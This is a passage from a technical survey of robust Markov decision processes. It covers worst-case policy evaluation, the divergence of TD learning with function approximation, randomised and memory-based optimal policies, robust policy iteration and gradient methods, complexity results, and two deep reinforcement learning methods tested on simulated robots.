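In the discounted problem, estimating a robust value over L1 balls never takes more samples than estimating the ordinary value, and it can take fewer. From every state the adversary can send a share $\rho$ of the probability to the worst state, so the values of any two states differ by at most $1/\rho$. Values that are closer together take fewer samples to estimate. The table applies the rates collected in the KL paper to the radii computed earlier from 60 transitions, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $p_{\min} = 0.2$. The rates leave out constants and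 logarithms, so the factors are rough.

| Set and radius | Samples compared with the standard problem |
|---|---|
| L1 ball, 0.4 | 0.5 times |
| Chi-square ball, 0.1 | 2 to 4 times |
| KL ball with swapped roles, 0.05 | 1 to 4 times |

The ranges reflect gaps between the number of samples known to be necessary and the number known methods use. For the long-run average, L1 balls can increase the number of samples needed instead of reducing it. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds an additional term in the sample count, proportional to the radius, when the required accuracy is high.

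These bounds are for finding a good policy. The lower bounds don't automatically apply to evaluation, because with one action per state there is no policy to find. Evaluating a deterministic policy chosen in advance also requires sampling only one state-action pair per state, which removes the factor $A$.

### When the values don't fit in a table

In large problems, the evaluator has to approximate the value function. The simplest approximation is $v(s) \approx \phi(s)\cdot\theta$, where $\phi(s)$ is a short list of features of the state and $\theta$ is a list of weights to learn. TD then alternates between a Bellman update, which produces new values, and a projection, which replaces them with the closest values that the features can represent. The measure of closeness weights each state by how often it occurs in the data.

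For ordinary evaluation, this works when the data come from the policy itself. The projection never increases distances in the weighted norm, and the Bellman update shrinks them because the system's own transitions leave the state frequencies unchanged. If the data come from elsewhere, the method can fail. *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2018) traces examples of divergence to 1995 and attributes precise conditions for convergence to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997).

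In robust evaluation, the data always come from the nominal model, but the recursion follows the worst-case model, which visits states in different proportions. *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (2017) therefore describes all robust methods as "necessarily off-policy".

The damage can occur with only two states. Neither state pays any reward, so both true values are 0. A single feature equals 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, so the approximate values are $\theta$ and $2\theta$, and $\theta = 0$ is exactly right. Under the nominal model, the system moves to the second state with probability 0.05 from either state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each exact projected update of ordinary TD multiplies $\theta$ by about 0.86, so any initial error shrinks to zero.

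If we now add an L1 ball of radius 0.4 and start at a slightly negative $\theta$, the second state has the lower estimated value, so the adversary raises its probability to 0.25. Both updated values are $0.9\times1.25\,\theta = 1.125\,\theta$. The first state makes up 95% of the data, so the projection mostly fits that state, and the new weight is $1.027\,\theta$. Repeated updates send $\theta$ to minus infinity.

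How different may the worst model be before this can happen? Let $\kappa$ be the largest ratio between an allowed transition probability and the nominal one. For any model in the set and any vector $x$, with $\bar d$ the long-run state frequencies under the nominal model,

$$\sum_s \bar d(s)\,(P_s\cdot x)^2 \;\le\; \sum_s \bar d(s)\,P_s\cdot x^2 \;\le\; \kappa\sum_s \bar d(s)\,\bar P_s\cdot x^2 \;=\; \kappa\sum_s \bar d(s)\,x(s)^2.$$

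The combined update therefore contracts if $\gamma\sqrt\kappa < 1$. *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning* (2013) proves convergence for a fixed policy under the stricter condition $\gamma\kappa < 1$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, even the looser condition requires the ratio $\kappa$ to be below about 1.23. The ratio is 5 in the two-state example and 1.5 in the machine example, where the breakdown probability may rise from 0.2 to 0.3. Chi-square and KL balls can multiply the probability of a rare transition many times over, so they often fail the condition too.

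Directly minimising the error in the robust Bellman equation is also difficult, because the worst case makes that error a nonconvex function of $\theta$. Mandal and colleagues instead hold the value estimate fixed for a block of updates, fit the weights to the resulting targets, and then replace the estimate. Their guarantee holds for every discount factor below 1 and for data from a single trajectory, but the trajectory length that suffices grows like $1/\varepsilon^6$. The error bound also includes the error of representing the updated values with the chosen features. That error is large in the two-state example, because the features can't represent two equal values. Fitting to fixed targets there still multiplies $\theta$ by 1.027 per block.

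*Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that avoids the mismatch. The evaluator needs a few simulators, such as models of an inventory system under low, normal and peak demand, and the adversary chooses how to mix them in each state. The algorithm starts with some mixture and evaluates the policy under it by sampling from the simulators. It then shifts the adversary's weights towards the simulators that gave low values, evaluates again, and returns an average of the estimates. Ordinary TD with features is safe here because every evaluation uses data that match the model being evaluated.

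The method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples to bring the error below $\varepsilon$, apart from the error due to what the features can't represent. This bound requires no condition on the discount factor or on how different the simulators are. The mixing weights can be chosen separately in each state, so the uncertainty set is s-rectangular. With two simulators of the machine, one at $\xi = 0$ and one at $\xi = 1$, the method would estimate 5.09, the value of the hull, rather than 7.03, the value for a single unknown $\xi$.

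## Using robust evaluation to improve a policy

A decision-maker who can evaluate policies will want the one with the highest robust value, which solves

$$\max_\pi\; \min_{P\in\mathcal U}\; \mu^\top v_{\pi,P},$$

where $v_{\pi,P}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under model $P$. If the transition model is known, some best policy always takes the same action in each state. When the model is uncertain, this depends on the uncertainty set.

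### When one action per state is enough

It remains true for (s,a)-rectangular sets, because the adversary chooses the transition probabilities for each action separately, so a mixture of actions can't beat the best single action. Grand-Clément proves this for every closed (s,a)-rectangular set, convex or not.

His earlier example with one uncertain state and $\gamma = 0.5$ shows the effect of linked actions. Action L leaves the state with probability $p$ for a reward of 1, and action H leaves with probability $1-p$ for a reward of 2.

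Suppose first that the two leaving probabilities are separate unknowns, each between 0.2 and 0.8. The adversary sets both to 0.2. Always taking L then has a robust value of 0.33, always taking H has 0.67, and every mixture falls in between, so H is best.

### When mixing actions is better

Now let both actions share one $p$ between 0 and 1, as in the original example. The set is s-rectangular and convex. If the policy takes L with probability $x$, its value is $4(1-x)/(2-x)$ at $p=0$, which falls as $x$ grows, and $2x/(1+x)$ at $p=1$, which rises. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, which gives $4(1-x)(1+x) = 2x(2-x)$, or $x^2+2x-2=0$, so $x = \sqrt3-1 \approx 0.73$. The robust value is then about 0.845, while a policy that always takes the same action has a robust value of 0.

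The best probability is irrational even though every number in the problem is an integer or a simple fraction, so a computer can only approximate the policy.

Grand-Clément shows that if the unknown rows of a state vary in $k$ dimensions, some best policy randomises over at most $k+1$ actions there. With a single unknown $p$, two actions are enough even if the state offers fifty. Randomising can still be hard to accept in practice. In his example of medical treatment, a doctor would have to explain why they chose a therapy at random.

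### Strong duality

Now the adversary chooses $p$ first and the decision-maker responds. At a given $p$, L is worth $2p/(1+p)$ and H is worth $4(1-p)/(2-p)$. The adversary minimizes the larger of the two, which again gives $p = \sqrt3-1$ and a value of 0.845.

The equality of the two values is called strong duality, and Grand-Clément proves it for all closed convex s-rectangular sets. Once the next-state values are fixed, the problem in a single state is linear in the action probabilities and linear in the transition probabilities, so the minimax theorem for games applies in each state. Rectangularity then allows the solutions for separate states to be combined into one policy and one model. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the return, because the return is neither concave in the policy nor convex in the model.

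Strong duality also explains why narrowing the range of $p$ may not improve the guarantee. If $p$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the adversary can still choose 0.73, so no policy can guarantee more than 0.845. The best guarantee is then 0.845 when the actions are linked through $p$, compared with 0.67 when their unknowns are separate.

The model $p = 0.73$ is in the interior of the set, whereas evaluation methods usually return a corner. As a result, repeatedly evaluating a policy and switching to the best response to its worst-case model can fail. From $x=0.5$, evaluation returns $p=1$, and the best response is to always choose L. The worst case for that policy is $p=0$, and the best response is to always choose H. The worst case for that policy is $p=1$ again, so the procedure alternates between two policies with a robust value of 0 and never finds the mixture.

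### When the best policy needs memory

Strong duality can fail if an s-rectangular set is not convex. In Grand-Clément's example, the system alternates between a start state and either a good state, which gives a reward of 1, or a bad state. An unknown $p$, either 0 or 1, determines which of two actions leads to the good state. Only the transitions from the start state are uncertain, so the set is s-rectangular, but it is not convex because it contains two models and none of their mixtures.

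A policy without memory does best by choosing each action half the time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it earns

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} = 2.37.$$

A policy that chooses at random on the first visit and learns $p$ from the result reaches the good state every time afterwards. It earns

$$\gamma\left(\frac12+\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\right) = 4.29,$$

compared with 4.74 for a decision-maker who knows $p$ from the start. No policy can guarantee more than 4.29. If the two models are equally likely, the first move succeeds half the time whatever the policy does.

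If the evaluator adds all the mixtures, the adversary can choose $p = 0.5$. Nothing the policy learns is then useful, and the best guarantee drops to 2.37. Adding the mixtures never changes the robust value of a fixed stationary policy, so the decision to include them matters when choosing a policy but not when evaluating a stationary one. If the unknown is which of two doors is locked, a door that is locked half the time isn't a plausible model, and a policy can benefit from memory.

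Coupled sets can reward memory even when they are convex. Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability $p$, anywhere from 0 to 1. The system tosses it and moves to the same state whatever the result, where the agent earns 1 for guessing the next toss correctly. Later the system earns 2 if it passes two gates, which open with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. Leave out discounting. An agent that has forgotten the first toss and guesses heads with probability $x$ earns $1-x$ in total at $p=0$ and $x$ at $p=1$, so it can guarantee at most 0.5. An agent that repeats the first result as its guess earns

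$$p^2+(1-p)^2+2p(1-p) = 1$$

for every $p$.

For a coupled set, the best policy can also depend on the starting state. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, only the immediate reward counts, and one unknown $p$ affects two states. In state 1 the best action earns $1-p$ on average. In state 2 the agent can take a bet worth $2p-1$ on average or decline it and earn 0. If the system always starts in state 2, the agent should decline, since $p$ may be 0. If the two starting states are equally likely, the agent should bet half the time in state 2. A higher $p$ then lowers its reward in state 1 and raises its reward in state 2 by the same amount, so it earns 0.25 on average for every $p$, while always declining guarantees only 0.

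Memory is hard to use in practice because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. Grand-Clément points out that a policy can drop its memory after enough steps and lose little. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the total discounted reward after step 66 is less than 0.01. But 66 steps still allow too many histories to list, so the general solution is usable only when a short summary of the past is enough, as in the example.

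### Robust policy iteration

For convex s-rectangular sets, the decision-maker can search among stationary policies by alternating two steps:

1. Evaluate the current policy to get its robust values.
2. In each state, hold these values fixed for the next states and find the action probabilities with the best worst case.

Step 2 differs from the failed shortcut because the adversary can respond to the new probabilities. In the shared-$p$ example, start from an even mixture, whose robust value is 0.667. Staying in the state is worth $0.5\times0.667 = 0.333$. With probability $x$ on L, the one-step worth is $0.333x+2(1-x)$ at $p=0$ and $x+0.333(1-x)$ at $p=1$. These are equal at $x = 5/7 \approx 0.714$, and the new policy has a robust value of 0.833. The next round gives 0.844, and the one after that is within 0.0001 of the best value. In exact arithmetic the search never stops, because every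 policy it visits has rational probabilities and the best policy has irrational ones.

Grand-Clément proves that each round multiplies the largest gap to the best robust value by at most $\gamma$. Here $\gamma$ is 0.5, but the gaps shrink more than tenfold per round.

If the values are within $\varepsilon$ of the best robust values, the policy that step 2 derives from them can have a robust value up to $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ below the best, which is $18\varepsilon$ at $\gamma=0.9$. It is therefore worth computing a separate lower bound on the final policy's robust value instead of relying on the values from the search.

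For a coupled set, this method finds the best policy for the rectangular hull. Li and colleagues warn that such a policy may be too conservative and perform poorly on new data. Using the exact robust value in step 1 wouldn't fix the method, because step 2 also treats the states as independent.

### Policy gradient

Policy gradient methods change the action probabilities a little at a time, in the direction that raises the return. The robust version, as Kumar and colleagues describe it, first finds a worst-case model $\hat P$ for the current policy and then takes the ordinary gradient at that model:

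$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \pi(a\mid s)} = \hat d(s)\,\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat v(s')\Big).$$

Here $\hat d$ and $\hat v$ are the occupancy measure and the value function under $\hat P$. A projection keeps the probabilities valid after each step.

The formula has no term for the adversary's reaction to a small change of policy. If $\hat P$ is the only worst-case model, that reaction has no first-order effect on the minimum.

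An evaluation that returns the wrong model can reverse the direction of the policy update. In the shared-$p$ example at $x=0.5$, the worst case is $p=1$ and the slope of the robust value in $x$ is $+0.89$, so the policy should take L more often. An evaluator with a reversed sign would return $p=0$, where the slope is $-1.78$. The nominal model $p=0.5$ also gives a negative slope, $-0.67$. Following either negative slope would lead to a policy that always takes H, which has a robust value of 0.

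Even with exact evaluation, the search may not settle. At the best policy, the worst case switches from $p=1$ to $p=0$, and the slope jumps from $+0.67$ to $-2.49$. A search with a constant step size of 0.01 moves up by about 0.007 per step until it overshoots, drops by about 0.025, and starts again. The step size has to shrink for the policy to converge.

Kumar and colleagues cite a bound on the order of $S^4A^2/\varepsilon^4$ updates to reach a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, for $S$ states and $A$ actions. With 100 states, 10 actions and an error of 0.1, that is $10^{14}$ updates before constants. The bound assumes an oracle, a procedure that supplies the exact gradient at a worst-case model for free. The cost of replacing the oracle depends on the set:

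| Uncertainty set | Cost of one update, without logarithms | With 100 states and 10 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Known model | $S^2A$ | $10^5$ |
| L_p balls, with separate or shared radii | $S^2A$ | $10^5$ |
| Other convex (s,a)-rectangular sets | $S^4A$ | $10^9$ |
| Other convex s-rectangular sets | $S^4A^3$ | $10^{11}$ |
| Non-convex s-rectangular or coupled sets | NP-hard in general | |

The computation for L_p balls is fast because it uses the rank-one formula, which allows negative probabilities. The running times for other convex sets are for general-purpose optimisation, and the specialised one-state solvers described earlier are much faster for common sets.

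For coupled sets, Li and colleagues criticise an earlier convergence proof for assuming an evaluation oracle without supplying one, and for assuming that each policy has only finitely many worst-case models. The second assumption can fail even without coupling, as in the shared-$p$ example, where every $p$ from 0 to 1 is a worst case for the best policy.

Their own method combines a policy update with an explicit evaluation step, and it takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ rounds to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. That count excludes the work inside each round, where Langevin dynamics may be far too slow. The faster deterministic search may return a model that isn't the worst case, which would give the wrong gradient.

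### How hard it is to find the best policy

Complexity results usually concern the yes-or-no question of whether any policy has a robust value of at least some threshold. Pérez studies this question for uncertainty sets made of polytopes, each described by linear inequalities.

For (s,a)-rectangular sets, the problem is in NP because the large linear program described earlier can check a proposed deterministic policy in polynomial time. If the discount factor is fixed, robust policy iteration solves the problem in polynomial time. The robust values of policies are fractions with a limited number of digits, so two different values can't be arbitrarily close. Since the error shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ per round, a number of rounds proportional to that number of digits is enough.

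For s-rectangular sets, the best policy may have irrational probabilities, so an algorithm can't simply write it down and check it. Pérez proves that the problem is in PSPACE by expressing it as a formula about real numbers and applying a known procedure for deciding such formulas. A computer can solve any problem in PSPACE with a polynomial amount of memory, but may need exponential time.

Evidence also suggests that the (s,a)-rectangular case is hard when the discount factor is part of the input. Pérez shows that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for parity games, in which two players move a token around a graph forever and the winner depends on whether the highest number visited infinitely often is even or odd. Whether parity games have a polynomial-time algorithm was a long-standing open question when his paper appeared. The reduction must use discount factors that approach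 1 as the games grow, because the problem is known to be solvable in polynomial time when the discount factor is fixed.

Grand-Clément writes the search for the best policy as a linear program when the uncertainty set is an (s,a)-rectangular polytope. This doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the program has a separate block of variables for every deterministic policy. With 20 states and two actions in each, that is more than a million blocks.

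Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) prove a sharper result for (s,a)-rectangular L∞ sets in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*. At a fixed discount factor, robust policy iteration is strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations doesn't depend on how many digits the inputs have. Yinyu Ye proved the corresponding result for known models in 2011, and other researchers extended it in 2013 to games in which two players take turns.

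A 2021 paper had already claimed a polynomial bound for L∞ sets, based on the result for games. Asadi and colleagues explain that this argument fails because translating a robust problem into a game creates one action for every corner of every uncertainty set, and L∞ balls can have exponentially many corners.

Their proof instead tracks how much probability the adversary moves between next states. It relies on a lemma about sums formed by adding and subtracting members of a finite set of numbers. There are exponentially many such sums, but their leading binary digits fall in relatively few positions. Aletheia, a mathematics agent built by Google DeepMind, later proved a stronger version of the underlying theorem.

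Once the agent's policy is fixed, only the adversary's policy iteration remains, and Asadi and colleagues prove that it is also strongly polynomial. For a fixed discount factor, the number of operations needed to evaluate a deterministic policy over L∞ sets therefore depends only on the number of states.

### Two deep reinforcement learning methods

Robots have continuous states, so their policies and value functions are usually neural networks, and exact evaluation is infeasible. Two methods from 2026 approximate the worst case in different ways, and both assume (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty sets.

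Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, use KL balls with the swapped roles. Their method, RAPO, keeps a collection of simulators with different physical parameters. For each state and action it draws $m$ next states from them and replaces the usual expected next-state value by

$$-\frac1\eta\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m e^{-\eta\,v(s'_j)}\Big)-\frac{\beta}{\eta},$$

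where $\beta$ is the radius. This is the earlier dual formula for these balls, with $\eta = 1/\lambda$. Instead of searching for the best $\eta$ from scratch each time, a neural network predicts it from the state and action, and a bisection step adjusts the prediction to fit the radius. Because the formula is flat at its maximum, a small error in $\eta$ has an even smaller effect on the value. The error from using only $m$ samples remains, and on average it makes the worst case look too good.

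RAPO also samples more often from the simulators in which the current policy does badly, within a second KL limit. It trains the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy gradient method.

Kim and Sreenath tested the method on a simulated drone that carries a payload on a cable along a set path. Training used payloads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m. The harder test used a 0.5 kg payload and a 1 m cable, and doubled the range of random forces.

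| Method | Error in training range (cm) | Error in harder test (cm) | Crashes in harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| PPO with randomly varied simulators | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| EPOpt (trains on the worst outcomes) | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| RARL (trains against a second learner) | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

The errors count only flights that didn't crash, so they understate how badly plain PPO did. The crash rates are less certain. The paper bases them on 20 episodes, but 20 episodes can't produce rates of 12% or 16%. If there were 20 episodes, zero crashes would still be compatible with a true crash rate of up to 14%.

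The other test used Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. Kim and Sreenath scaled its mass, inertia, friction and motor strength, one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal value. Between 0.8 and 1.2, RAPO performed about as well as PPO. Outside that range, PPO's returns collapsed, while RAPO's declined only modestly.

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) leaves training unchanged and adds robustness when the agent acts. The agent already has a policy, a value function and a learned model of its environment. Before each action, it simulates several steps ahead and shifts every predicted next state, within a small distance, in the direction that lowers that state's value. It then picks the action that does best in these pessimistic simulations.

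This method uses the nominal value function because the agent never learned a robust one. Looking one step ahead is therefore a single robust Bellman update of the nominal values. In the machine example with independent ranges, that update lowers the value of a working machine from 7.19 to 7.05, and five steps of lookahead lower it to 6.4, which is still above the robust value of 5.09. Herremans and colleagues acknowledge that longer simulations need not approach the robust value, since the nominal values may also steer the adversary in the wrong direction.

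The tests used Reacher, a simulated arm, and Hopper, a one-legged robot, with five training runs each. They varied damping and gear ratio for the arm, and torso mass and friction for the hopper. The method reduced the loss of performance in every case. On Reacher, planning ahead without the adversary gave much of the gain, but in other tests often only the pessimistic shifts helped.

On Hopper with a changed torso mass, shifts with radii from 0.045 to 0.075 worked well, but a radius of 0.12 made performance worse. The agent has to stop a simulation when several learned models disagree about the next state. Without that rule, its performance on Reacher fell below that of the original policy.

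Neither set of tests matches the rectangular assumption. A robot's mass is the same in every state and stays fixed for the whole episode, so the uncertainty is coupled. Kim and Sreenath acknowledge this and note that only the random forces on the drone, which change at every step, come close to a rectangular set.

KL balls also handle such changes poorly because Walker2d's simulators are deterministic. A robot with a different mass usually lands in a next state that the training simulators never produce, so the KL divergence is infinite and no finite radius includes the changed robot. The uncertainty set of Herremans and colleagues avoids this problem because it is based on how far the next state moves. Both methods' good results outside the training range show that the policies generalise, but the uncertainty sets do not guarantee those results.

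The parameter sweeps on Walker2d are closer to robust evaluation than the training method is. Each sweep evaluates a fixed policy at 11 values of one shared parameter, which is the grid method for a coupled set. The lowest average return in a sweep estimates the policy's robust value when only that parameter is unknown, with error from sampling noise and the gaps between grid points. Varying all four parameters together on the same grid would take 14,641 combinations.
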